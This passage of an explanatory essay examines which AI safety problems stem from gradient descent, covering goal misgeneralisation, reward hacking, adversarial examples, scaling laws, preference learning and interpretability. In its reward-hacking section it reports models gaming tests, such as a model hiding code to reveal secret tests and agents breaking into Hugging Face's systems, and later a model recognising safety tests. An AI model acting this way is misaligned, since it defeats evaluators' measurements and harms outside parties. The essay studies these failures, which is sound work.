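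These results don't prove that architecture has stopped mattering. Two of the worst-performing methods had been reported to improve far larger mixture-of-experts models, and Gundlach and colleagues' results give a reason why a method could fail at 3 billion parameters and help at 600 billion. Six of the seven improvements that finished training at 3 billion parameters had no statistically significant gain at the smaller size, yet all seven stayed ahead of the baseline. Zhao and colleagues used one recipe without tuning it for each method. They also left out linear attention and similar replacements, the changes that Solar's and NVIDIA's engineers made.

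Most of the changes that passed the test in 2021 have lasted, though. Narang and colleagues found gains from SwiGLU (a gated activation), RMS normalisation (a simpler form of normalisation) and mixture of experts. The first two are part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline five years later, and the third is in all the large 2026 models described here.

### Did architecture and recipe change at the same rate?

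The two columns below give approximate dates for when each change became common in leading systems. The ideas are often much older.

| Years | Architecture | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Convolutional networks for images, LSTMs for language, residual connections | Usually one stage, on labelled examples of one task |
| 2017–2019 | Transformers replace LSTMs | Pretraining on text, then fine-tuning for each task |
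| 2020–2021 | Early mixture-of-experts transformers | Much larger pretraining, with tasks given in the prompt |
| 2022–2023 | Transformers with new activations and normalisation | Human demonstrations and feedback, with text and parameters scaled equally |
| 2024–2025 | Mixture of experts in leading open models | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems |
| 2026 | Hybrids of softmax attention with linear attention or Mamba | Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, then merging of specialists |

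Architecture and the training recipe changed at different rates. Until 2017 architecture changed faster, as image and language researchers replaced whole designs while training mostly stayed a single stage. For roughly the next eight years the recipe changed faster. Developers added a new kind of training every two years or so, while the transformer kept its attention formula and got new components around it. In 2026 both are changing, at least among open models.

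New architectures tend to replace old ones. The LSTM, for example, has almost disappeared from frontier language models, though its running summary has returned in another form. By contrast, developers add new training stages to the old ones, so a 2026 model is still pretrained on text and trained on example answers before reinforcement learning starts.

Any such count is crude, since there is no common unit for a new attention layer and a new training stage. Efficiency estimates don't supply one, because they mostly measure pretraining. Instruction tuning barely registers in them, although it changed what people could do with a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, with much higher running costs. Another measure is the share of weights a new model can reuse. When Solar's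 developers moved to hybrid attention, they could carry over only about 2.3% of the new model's parameters from its predecessor, so nearly all of its weights started from scratch. This overstates the change in design, since weights are reusable only where the old and new tables match, and a larger network of the same design would also have many tables that don't.

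## Which safety problems come with gradient descent itself?

Safety problems that follow from gradient descent itself should last as long as developers keep using it, even if architectures and training recipes change. Five properties plausibly follow from it: internal workings that nobody wrote by hand and few people can interpret, goals that the training data don't fully determine, exploitation of flawed rewards, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and smooth improvement with scale. A lot of safety planning relies on smooth improvement, though it is not itself a safety problem.

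Two checks help show whether a safety problem comes from a particular architecture, from gradient descent, or from something more general. If the problem appears in convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks alike, no single architecture is the cause. If it also appears in systems that never used gradient descent, the cause is probably something more general, such as optimising against a measure. In that case, many possible replacements for neural networks would have the problem too.

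### Internal workings that nobody wrote

Programmers normally have to understand a task before they can write instructions for it. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra contrasts this with searching over programs, using tic-tac-toe as an example. Someone who plays badly could list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the winner. They would need only a template for a legal strategy and a way to keep score. Nobody would have written the winning program, and the person who found it may not know why it wins.

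Gradient descent is an efficient way to search through possible programs. The architecture is the template, each setting of the weights is a candidate program, and the gradient shows which small change to the weights to make next. The loss doesn't reward tidy internal structure, so a network could detect wheels with one neuron or with a pattern spread over thousands, and training favours whichever lowers the loss more. Developers have to study the trained network to learn which it uses, and they may never find out.

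Developers of very different networks did not fully understand what they had trained. The AlexNet team learned only after training that the part of the network on one graphics card had specialised in colour, and DeepSeek's engineers could not fully explain why their fixes for loss spikes in their transformer worked. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network do, have explained pieces of both kinds of network, but nobody can read a frontier model the way a programmer reads code.

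Any search that optimizes a score, even a search over tic-tac-toe strategies, can produce a program that nobody wrote. Whether people can understand the result depends on what the search fills in. Linear regression produces a slope and an intercept, which are easy to interpret, while training a large network produces billions of numbers with no assigned meaning. Other methods can produce unreadable results too. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure part of a chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but he could not fully explain how, and it stopped working properly when he disabled some cells that had no wired connection to the output. Still, only gradient descent has so far set the weights of a frontier system, so in practice unreadability on that scale comes with gradient descent.

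### Goals that the training data leave open

Training scores a network only on its training data. If two behaviours score equally well on every training example, something other than the score determines which one the network learns.

A model with two weights shows which solution gradient descent reaches when several fit the training data equally well. The model scores positions in a video game, and reaching a coin should score 1. Its output is y = w₁·c + w₂·e, where c is 1 at the coin and e is 1 at the right-hand end of the level. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so c and e are always equal, and any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly.

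- Start with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.7. The output at the coin is 0.8 and the loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The slope is the same for both weights, 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4, so both rise by the same amount at every step.
- Training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, where the loss is zero.
- Now move the coin to the middle of the level. The model gives the coin 0.2 and the right-hand end 0.8.

The reward was correct throughout, but the model still scores the wrong place four times as high as the coin. If the two starting weights had been swapped, the coin would have scored higher. Gradient descent also tends to rely more on stronger signals, which are easier to pick up. Suppose the right-hand end produces a signal of 3 where the coin produces 1, perhaps because a wall takes up more of the picture. From starting weights of zero, training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, so the end of the level supplies 0.9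 of the score and the coin 0.1.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The game was designed to study generalisation, so a program generates as many different levels as researchers want, and agents can be tested on levels they have never seen. But the coin is always at the far right, so "collect the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every level, which makes the goal ambiguous.

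Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network on 100,000 game levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what they intended. They then put the coin in random reachable places and let the agent play without further training. It still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

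An agent that only runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that picked at random between moving right, up-right and down-right. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's remedy, and they scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, though one of the original researchers told them their method was reasonable.

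"Go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall. To test which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position and helps to steer training. The critic's estimates peaked just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The network had therefore learned two different unintended targets from one training run with a correct reward.

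Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Their definition compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour, that it is pursuing some goal or that it is following an arbitrary fixed rule. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if it gets low reward in the new setting and its behaviour is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world where they could calculate both probabilities, a direct route to the wrong square had a 99.99% chance of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a mostly aimless walk had a 7% chance. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The definition is about behaviour and does not require a network to contain anything like a stated goal.

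The distinction is useful because an agent that breaks down in a new setting mostly gets stuck, while one that still navigates well can do more harm by going a long way in the wrong direction.

### Does the failure depend on the design?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a convolutional network that fed into an LSTM. The agent also ran to the end of the level. Its average reward was nearly the same when the coin was made invisible, so it was probably hitting the coin only by accident.

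Researchers found that Gopher, a DeepMind transformer language model with 280 billion parameters, could pick up the wrong rule from ambiguous examples. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknown variables and the model asks for each value before answering. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?". All ten samples fitted both a rule of asking at least one question and a rule of asking only for missing values. The researchers didn't change any weights, so the ambiguity in the examples was enough to cause the error.

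The same failure can occur without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that searches for three weights, for cost, stops and night flights, that explain a customer's past choices. The customer likes cheap daytime flights but cares most about avoiding stops. In both of her bookings she took the only non-stop flight, which flew at night. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 explain those choices, and so do 1, −5 and 2. If the search settles on the second set, the assistant will prefer expensive night flights.

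This means the ambiguity comes from learning from examples in general. Gradient descent, the architecture and the starting weights determine how a network resolves it. Most of these cases were set up to show the failure, as Shah and colleagues point out, so they provide little evidence of how common it is. Some cases arose by accident, though. One system for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph.

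More varied training data works well in CoinRun, where randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. But this approach requires knowing in advance which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success with training that searches for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, which reduces the need to guess the right feature.

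### Language models that learned to answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions in which option A was always correct. They then trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct choice and the required answer format. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

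On 135 new questions with shuffled options, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 82% right after the shuffled training. After the "always A" training, it got 31% right, which is close to guessing, and chose A 94% of the time. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 67% to 26% and chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the Llama model was larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

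Many of the affected models could still do the mathematics. Asked how much more one juice box costs than another, one model correctly reasoned that the answer was $2, which was option D, and then chose A. A language model used as a judge found this kind of mismatch in about 66% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 6% after the shuffled training. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, found 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both methods show a large rise. The written reasoning was also a poor guide to what determined the answer, so a transformer can remain hard to interpret even when it shows its working.

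The habit of choosing A sometimes spread to other subjects and persisted after corrective training. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answer options, two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of questions about biology, logic and other subjects. Mishra and colleagues chose an unusually strong and obvious flaw, the models are small by 2026 standards, and the test on other subjects had only 50 questions. The results are good evidence that the mechanism carries over from game-playing networks to transformers, but weak evidence about how often it affects frontier models.

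Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a more precise account of how reinforcement learning can pick one behaviour over another. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed behaviours, where behaviour i has weight w_i and earns average reward r_i. Gradient training pushes the score that controls each weight by

w_i × (r_i − the average reward of the whole mixture)

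Suppose two behaviours both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while a third earns 0 and has a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8. The push on each behaviour is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, so the pushes are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The behaviour that earns nothing dies out, but the more common of the two successful behaviours also keeps increasing its lead over the other, although they earn the same reward. This happens even if the developers wanted the less common one.

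Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. On the B questions, which were identical apart from the label, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common.

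### Exploiting a flawed reward

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training levels didn't show which goal it was meant to teach. In reward hacking, or specification gaming, the reward itself is wrong because it is given for something the designers didn't want. The Llama model that always chose A would have lost reward as soon as the options were shuffled, whereas a reward hacker keeps getting it.

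Gradient descent can produce this because it moves the weights in whatever direction raises the measured reward, and the designers' intentions affect training only through that measurement. In the earlier example, three of a hundred attempts at a maths problem were right. Suppose a fourth passes the answer check by a trick. It earns the same reward, so training strengthens it as much as it strengthens each real solution. If the trick is easier to repeat than a real solution, it will make up a larger share of the successes in the next round.

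The best-known early example is from OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which an agent was trained on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar when they trained convolutional networks to play Atari games using a reward model learned from human judgements. In some games the agents found behaviour that the reward model scored highly while the real game score stayed low.

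By 2026 the same problem had made it hard to measure what language models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model tries to score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

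| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the test is reliable |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Tracing the cheating to a flawed training reward is an inference, because METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, and OpenAI has not published the rewards it used in training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

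It's unclear how quickly the problem is growing, because researchers lack good ways to measure it. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), current methods are underdeveloped and often rely on a language model reading an agent's reasoning after the fact. A drop in observed misbehaviour could also be misleading. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and would worry that later models had learned to avoid detection if they showed much less of it.

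### Would another training method avoid reward exploitation?

One could object that reward exploitation doesn't belong here because it has little to do with gradient descent. Any process that selects for a high score will favor whatever raises that score. For example, schools under pressure to raise test results teach to the test.

Evidence from computing supports the objection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects cases from evolutionary algorithms, which copy and randomly alter candidate programs and keep the ones that score best. In one case, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. Plainly broken programs suddenly began getting perfect scores because one candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when it had nothing to compare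 against. This is quite close to what GPT-5.6 Sol did with hidden tests, though the evolutionary system had no neural network.

The objection therefore seems right that gradient descent is not the cause of reward exploitation, which can arise in any system optimised against a measure. A future frontier system built without gradient descent would still be exposed to it if its developers selected the system by a score. Research on designing scores that are hard to cheat, or on detecting cheating, would still be useful after such a change, but a remedy that works by adjusting gradients would not. Developers can also learn from people who have dealt with the problem outside AI, such as auditors and exam boards.

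The training method still affects how serious the problem is. A programmer who finds that an evolved program deletes files can discard the program and repair the scoring code. Gradient descent stores a successful trick in the same weights as everything else the model can do, where it is hard to find and may influence behaviour on unrelated tasks. Most opportunities to exploit flawed rewards arise in reinforcement learning, so exposure to them has probably grown with that stage's share of computing power.

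### Small changes to the input

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. AlexNet was among the networks they tested. Adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images, which suggested that the weakness did not come from a single training run.

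Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation a year later. A classifier sums many small contributions, so tiny changes to its inputs can have a large effect if they all push the total the same way. A simple classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image by a weight and add up the products. If the typical weight is 0.01 and each number changes by 0.01, the total can shift by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. With only 100 inputs, the same change would shift it by 0.01.

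In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues traced the weakness to the data instead. Images contain faint patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network relies on these patterns even though they are easy to disturb. The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves convolution or attention. Transformers that classify images have the same weakness. In language models the nearest equivalent is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

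Neither account is limited to gradient descent. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Goodfellow showed in 2016 that support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that altered images made for one kind of model often fool another. The problem therefore affects fitted classifiers with many inputs, not only neural networks. Some classifiers are much less sensitive than others, mainly because of how developers train them.

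More than a decade of work has made networks harder to fool with altered inputs, but hasn't solved the problem. Training on altered images helps, but usually makes a network somewhat worse on ordinary ones. On a standard test with small images, the best published network of 2024 still mislabelled about a quarter of the altered pictures, even though the test limited the size of the changes. Developers of language models also add safeguards outside the model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for Google DeepMind to train models to refuse harmful requests, then add monitoring and limits on who can use dangerous capabilities. They describe removing a dangerous capability from a model as "elusive" so far.

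### Smooth improvement with scale

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured in 2017 how a network's error falls as its training data grow, for image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. The image classifiers were convolutional and the language models recurrent. After a flat stretch with very little data, the error in each case followed roughly the same kind of curve:

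error = a × m^(−b) + c

Here m is the amount of training data, c is the error that more data can't remove, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. For images b was about 0.3, so ten times the data roughly halved the error. For language models predicting the next word it was about 0.07, so ten times the data cut the loss by about 15%. Three years later OpenAI researchers found similar power laws for transformers, the Kaplan laws, in data, parameters and computation. For computation the exponent was 0.05, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%. The curves held over many orders of magnitude.

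There is no settled theory of why this happens. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that a network learns a very large number of separate skills, the most useful first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², then learning the first 10 leaves an error of about 1/10, and learning the first 100 leaves about 1/100. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but the total error falls along a smooth power law. This argument doesn't require gradient descent, and smooth gains from data are older than modern neural networks. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained four kinds of learning program to choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". All four were still improving steadily at a billion words of text. But among methods tried so far, neural networks have kept improving smoothly for longest and on the widest range of tasks, so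 it is reasonable to put the long trends at the stable level.

Later work has qualified the early results. Hestness and colleagues believed that a better architecture moved the curve down without making it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison suggests otherwise, at least for computation, because the LSTM fell further behind the transformer as the target became harder. Kaplan's formulas also gave the wrong split between parameters and text, and they describe pretraining, which now accounts for less of what a frontier model can do.

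The most important qualification for safety is that abilities may not improve smoothly even when loss does. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. As the model's accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Scores on whole answers can therefore seem to jump suddenly while accuracy on each token improves steadily. Loss can also hide differences between designs. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a modified transformer nearly matched the baseline's loss but scored far lower.

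Safety plans rely on smoothness because it gives developers time to find out what goes wrong. The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues assumes that general capabilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually, so developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few steps. The plan allows for fast progress in calendar time, since AI systems might speed up research. The power laws support the assumption for average performance on text. They are much weaker evidence about a particular dangerous ability, which could improve suddenly, as in the example of the five-token answer.

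### The five properties by level

The table gives the most general level at which there is evidence for each property. A property at a more general level than gradient descent still affects every neural network, and would probably affect a successor too. The third column shows what design details can change.

| Property | Most general level | What finer details decide |
|---|---|---|
| Workings that nobody wrote | Any system optimised against a measure | Very little |
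| Workings that few can read | The stable level, with rare cases outside it | How many parameters there are, and how far interpretability methods work on the architecture |
| Goals left open by training data | Any system that learns from examples | Which goal a network ends up with, through its architecture, starting weights and variety of data |
| Exploitation of a flawed reward | Any system optimised against a measure | How many openings there are, mainly through the share of reinforcement learning in the recipe |
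| Sensitivity to small changes in input | Fitted classifiers with many inputs, including some without gradient descent | How severe it is, mainly through the training recipe |
| Smooth improvement with scale | The stable level for long trends, and other learning methods over shorter ranges | How steep the curve is, and when particular abilities appear |

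## Which safety methods carried over when designs changed?

A safety problem that comes with gradient descent will outlast a change of architecture, but a method for dealing with it may not. Two lines of research have a long enough record to check whether methods carry over. Training on human preferences moved from agents that play Atari games to chatbots, and interpretability moved from image classifiers to language models. Researchers in both fields kept their central ideas through several changes of design but rebuilt most of the tools and techniques around them.

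### A reward learned from comparisons

In 2017 reinforcement learning worked best on tasks with a reward that a program could calculate, such as the score in a game. Nobody can write such a formula for a well-cleaned table, and an approximate formula invites the agent to exploit it. This safety concern was part of the motivation for Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People can't grade every action either, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and the agent learned from its predictions. Three processes ran side by side:

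1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. A person watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and said which was better, or that they were equal or impossible to compare.
3. Gradient descent adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a reward. With R₁ as the sum of the rewards in clip 1 and R₂ as the sum in clip 2, the probability depends only on their difference, as in the instruction tuning formula that came later:

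P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. Suppose each clip has three moments, and the model predicts rewards of 1, 0.5 and 1 for clip 1, and 0.5, 0 and 0 for clip 2. The sums are 2.5 and 0.5, so the model gives clip 1 a probability of 0.88. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is 0.13 and the weights change little. If the person prefers clip 2, the loss is 2.13. Its slope is then 0.88 with respect to each reward in clip 1 and −0.88 with respect to each reward in clip 2, so the next step lowers clip 1's rewards and raises clip 2's. The person never says which moment mattered, but over many comparisons, the kinds of moment that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with high rewards.

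The formula is a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless answer could not move the model too far. If the sums differ by 5, the clip with the lower sum has a 0.7% chance of being preferred under the plain formula and a 5.6% chance with the random answers included.

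On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and agents rarely discover overtaking by random exploration. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

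The timing of the comparisons mattered. When the team collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only from clips of early play, so it captured only part of what the game rewards.

### From Atari to chatbots

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added demonstrations by human experts, which helped with games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns any reward. In the same study, Borja Ibarz and colleagues found agents exploiting the reward model.

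In 2019 OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-2, a transformer language model. People now compared passages of text, and the agent's actions were tokens. Two of the team's changes lasted. The reward model and the agent both started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, so neither had to learn English from comparisons, and the team added the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model that is now part of instruction tuning. But when the researchers trained the model to summarise, it mostly copied sentences from the source, which was an easy way to please people who were judging quickly.

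A 2020 follow-up focused on summaries, with larger models and more careful labelling. People preferred its summaries to those from models trained only to imitate human ones. When the researchers optimised too hard against the reward model, its scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the procedure to requests of all kinds. It combined demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning in the order that became standard for instruction tuning, and people preferred its answers to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was much smaller.

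By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alongside training on human preferences. For a maths problem or a program with tests, an answer checker takes less computation than a reward model, though models can cheat it too. No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful, so developers still rely on judgements from people for these qualities, or from AI models that stand in for people. Some developers have dropped the separate reward model. In 2023 Stanford researchers showed how to put the comparison formula directly into the language model's loss.

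| Part of the method | Atari and robots, 2017 | Chatbots since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What people are asked | Which of two is better? | The same |
| Link between reward and choice | The difference in reward sets the probability | The same |
| What people compare | Clips of one to two seconds | Written answers |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 neurons for robots, or a small convolutional network for Atari, both trained from scratch | A pretrained transformer with a new output |
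| The agent at the start | Random weights | Pretrained on text, then trained on example answers |
| Protection against a misled reward model | New comparisons throughout training | A penalty for drifting, often with further rounds of comparisons |

Neither of the two rows that stayed the same involves pixels, convolution or attention. The formula requires two pieces of behaviour, someone who can tell which is better, and a model that gradient descent can fit to the answers. A chatbot meets those conditions as well as a game-playing agent does. The other rows had to change because their original parts were designed for video frames and agents trained from scratch.

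### Circuits in an image network

Interpretability researchers made a similar move. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, mainly in a convolutional image classifier called InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

1. The basic units of a network are features, such as "curved edge" or "dog's head". Each is a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
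2. The weights join features into circuits, small parts of the network that carry out a computation people can understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Interpretability researchers call this universality.

Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They tested this in several ways. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs that excited one detector, it stopped responding and the next one in the family started. The weights connecting an earlier curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, and the large positive weights lay along the shape of the curve. *Curve Circuits* (2021), from the same project, set the weights of an artificial network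 by hand, using the algorithm read from InceptionV1. The artificial network's neurons responded to test curves much as the trained ones did.

Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features across several neurons to fit in more features than they have neurons, and called this superposition.

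### What transformers added

From 2021, some of the same researchers studied transformers at Anthropic. The first claim and the idea of superposition needed little change, because transformers also have layers of neurons that tend to have several meanings each. But InceptionV1 had nothing like attention heads, the parallel attention computations in a transformer layer, so researchers had to work out from scratch what these heads do.

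The best-known result is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. For example, if a text includes "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with one token for each name, the circuit raises the probability that the model predicts "Lovelace" next.

1. At "Lovelace", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and records that this token was "Ada".
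2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for a position with the record "came after Ada". It finds "Lovelace" and raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token.

Attention weights can be a misleading guide to what a model is using. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examines small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. Networks that solve the task equally well can have very different attention patterns, so a single pattern, read without the rest of the network, may reveal little about the algorithm.

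### Separating features that share neurons

Superposition works if few features are active at once. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features, "cat", "car" and "text", by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart.

- If only "cat" is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). Multiplying this by each direction, entry by entry, and adding up gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves "cat" alone.
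- If "cat" and "car" are both present, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). The same readout gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features remain, at half strength.
- If all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

The first neuron responds to all three features, so studying it by itself would be confusing. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. It first turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, and then rebuilds x from them:

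fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ), x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts e, b and d to bring the rebuilt x̂ close to x, with a penalty on the total of the feature strengths that pushes the autoencoder to explain each activation with a few features. Ideally, people can then tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

### Reading intermediate layers

Another family of tools estimates what a network would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the middle layers of image networks and could read predictions from them. The logit lens of 2020 did something similar for transformers without training a classifier. It takes a middle layer's activations and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. The tuned lens of 2023 added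 a small learned correction for each layer, partly inspired by the work on image networks.

The latest step is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. A model may use a different code for the same concept in different layers, so the logit lens gives unreadable results in early layers. The Jacobian lens estimates how each layer's code translates into the last one. For an activation h in some layer, researchers use backpropagation to compute how a small change in h would alter the final layer, at the current token and at all later ones. They average these slopes over a thousand texts to get a table J, and then read

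lens(h) = softmax(W · J · h)

W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token. The full version also rescales J · h before applying W. Because of the averaging, the result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say in general, whether or not it says them in this text.

In tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, these words often described something the model had worked out but not written. When it read code with an error, the lens showed that it had noticed the bug. When researchers asked it to count to five, words such as "halfway" appeared. In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The researchers also used the findings of another safety method as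 a test case for the lens. They applied it to a model deliberately trained to please the biases of reward models, and it showed "reward" and "bias".

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the lens can only name concepts that fit in one token, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and captures the underlying structure only approximately. But it relies mainly on an average slope, and slopes can be computed in any network that can be trained by gradient descent. The rest of the method requires a residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and a vocabulary of output tokens. It does not require attention, so the lens could plausibly work on other language model designs.

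### Testing the tools on recurrent models

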